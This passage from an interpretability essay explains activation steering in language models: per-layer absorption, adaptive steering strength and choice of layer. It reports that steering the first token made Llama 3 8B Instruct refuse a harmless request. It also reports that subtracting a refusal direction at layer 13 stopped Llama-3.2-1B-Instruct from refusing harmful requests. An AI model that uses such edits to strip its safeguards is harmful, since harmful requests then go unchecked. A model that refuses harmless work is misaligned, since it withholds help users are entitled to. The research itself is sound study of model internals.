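This is less of a problem for a single layer than for the whole network. Ten layers that each shrink a small deviation by 20% leave only 11% of it, although each layer alone preserves 80%. Steering at every layer could replace what the layers remove. *First-Order Steering* (2026), which derives steering vectors from changes to a model's weights, tested this on behaviours such as using analogies or bullet points. Moving from one layer to all layers raised the average instruction-following rate from 64.7% to 81.2% in a Qwen model and from 32.0% to 34.3% in a Gemma model, but lowered it from 42.5% to 35.4% in a Mistral model. Absorption by later layers can't fully explain these results, because steering at every layer should then have helped all three models.

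Thresholds like these can exist without interference, but interference can make strong steering less precise. If the direction v overlaps with another feature's direction by 0.3, steering with a strength of 1.7 pushes that feature past 0.5 as well. The same happens without interference if v mixes in other features, for example because the texts used to find it differ in more than one respect. In both cases, the useful strengths are intermediate, like the length that Mack and Turner found.

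### Adapting the strength to the input

If each input has its own threshold, it makes sense to choose the steering strength separately for each one. Finlayson and colleagues did this when steering Llama 3.1 8B from English to Chinese. Their steering vector was the difference between the average activations of Chinese and English Wikipedia text at layer 16. They moved each activation along the steering direction and measured how fast the output of the following layers changed. They then chose the strength that moved the activation to the point in the next basin where the output changed most slowly, up to a maximum strength. If the only other basin lay in the opposite direction, the activation was usually already in the Chinese one, so they left it unchanged. In fewer than 0.5% of cases, they found no second basin and used a fixed strength.

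They compared this with the original vector, a fixed strength tuned on 1,000 activations from English Wikipedia, and the best strength for each activation, found by trying different strengths. The table shows how often the most likely next token was in Chinese or in another language. The remaining tokens, such as punctuation, fit more than one language.

| Method | Wikipedia, not Chinese | Wikipedia, Chinese | Other web text, not Chinese | Other web text, Chinese |
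|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original vector | 17.16% | 59.23% | 18.74% | 58.61% |
| Tuned fixed strength | 11.18% | 68.07% | 8.18% | 74.81% |
| Adaptive strength | 10.55% | 69.10% | 6.61% | 77.94% |
| Best possible strength | 4.43% | 79.13% | 3.92% | 82.36% |

Most of the improvement comes from tuning the fixed strength. On web text from outside Wikipedia, the adaptive method then reduced non-Chinese outputs from 8.18% to 6.61% and raised Chinese ones from 74.81% to 77.94%. Finlayson and colleagues describe these as a 19% reduction and a 4% increase, which are relative changes. The method closed about two fifths of the remaining gap to the best possible strength on this text, but only 9% on Wikipedia text. Adapting the strength therefore seems most useful when the text differs from the text used for tuning.

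The gains are statistically significant and fit the idea that steering works by moving activations between basins. But Finlayson and colleagues didn't compare their method with simpler ways of adapting the strength, such as moving every activation equally far along the Chinese direction, so some of the benefit may come from varying the strength between inputs rather than from the basins. The test covers only one model and one pair of languages, and it checks the script of the next token, not whether the Chinese text makes sense.

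Experimenters normally steer every token of a reply a little. In another experiment, Finlayson and colleagues steered only the first token, but more strongly, into the basin for refusals. This was enough to make Llama 3 8B Instruct refuse a harmless request. The activations of the later tokens then lay in the refusal basin without further steering. The basin may not be what kept them there, because the later tokens also followed text that had already begun to refuse.

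The adaptive method uses only the flat regions and the boundaries between them, so it should work equally well whether or not interference created them.

### When a fixed vector is enough

The threshold example also suggests when adapting the steering strength for each input is worthwhile. Suppose the target feature's reading varies between inputs with a spread of 0.14, as before, and an unwanted feature's reading varies independently with the same spread. Suppose also that each unit of steering raises the unwanted feature's reading by 0.1. A fixed strength of 1 then turns on the target for more than 99.9% of inputs and the unwanted feature for only 0.2%, so adapting the strength would bring almost no benefit.

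If each unit of steering raises the unwanted feature by 0.5 instead, a fixed strength of 0.8 turns on the target for 98% of inputs but also turns on the unwanted feature for 24%. Setting the strength separately for each input, so that the target reads 0.55, turns on the target every time and the unwanted feature for only 8% of inputs. Adaptive steering therefore helps most when the useful range is narrow compared with the differences between inputs. A purer steering vector would widen the range and might help just as much.

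A fixed vector can work well in the right layer. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) describes subtracting a refusal direction from the activations of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. At layer 13, the model stopped refusing harmful requests. At layer 0, its answers were identical to those without steering. However, the layer 0 vector may have been a poor one, since it separated harmful from harmless prompts with 65% accuracy, compared with 100% at layer 13. The difference between the layers is therefore not good evidence of a plateau.

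The best layer to steer can also depend on the input. *Where to Steer* (2026) constructs a small example with two layers and four inputs, in which steering works best at the first layer for two inputs and at the second for the other two. Steering at the wrong layer moves the behaviour away from the target. The example depends on a nonlinear response, since in a linear version the second layer would always be better. The example proves that steering at a fixed layer can fail, but it doesn't show how often this happens in language models.

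A useful steering direction can be easier to find than a useful strength, because even a local linear method may find the direction. *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors* calculates which small changes in one layer have the largest effect on another. Steering along these directions changed the model's token scores nearly as much as steering with MELBO did and took a fraction of the computation, although MELBO had a modest advantage when the model wrote full answers. Mack had less success with a closely related method on Qwen-1.8B. For one prompt, the directions with the greatest local curvature had no interesting effect at any strength. These are the same directions that the Jacobian method uses when the search maximises the squared change in the later layer, so the disagreement probably comes from the models, prompts or layers. The Jacobian paper's result shows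 that a plateau needn't hide which directions matter, but the experimenter still has to find the useful strength by trying larger steps.
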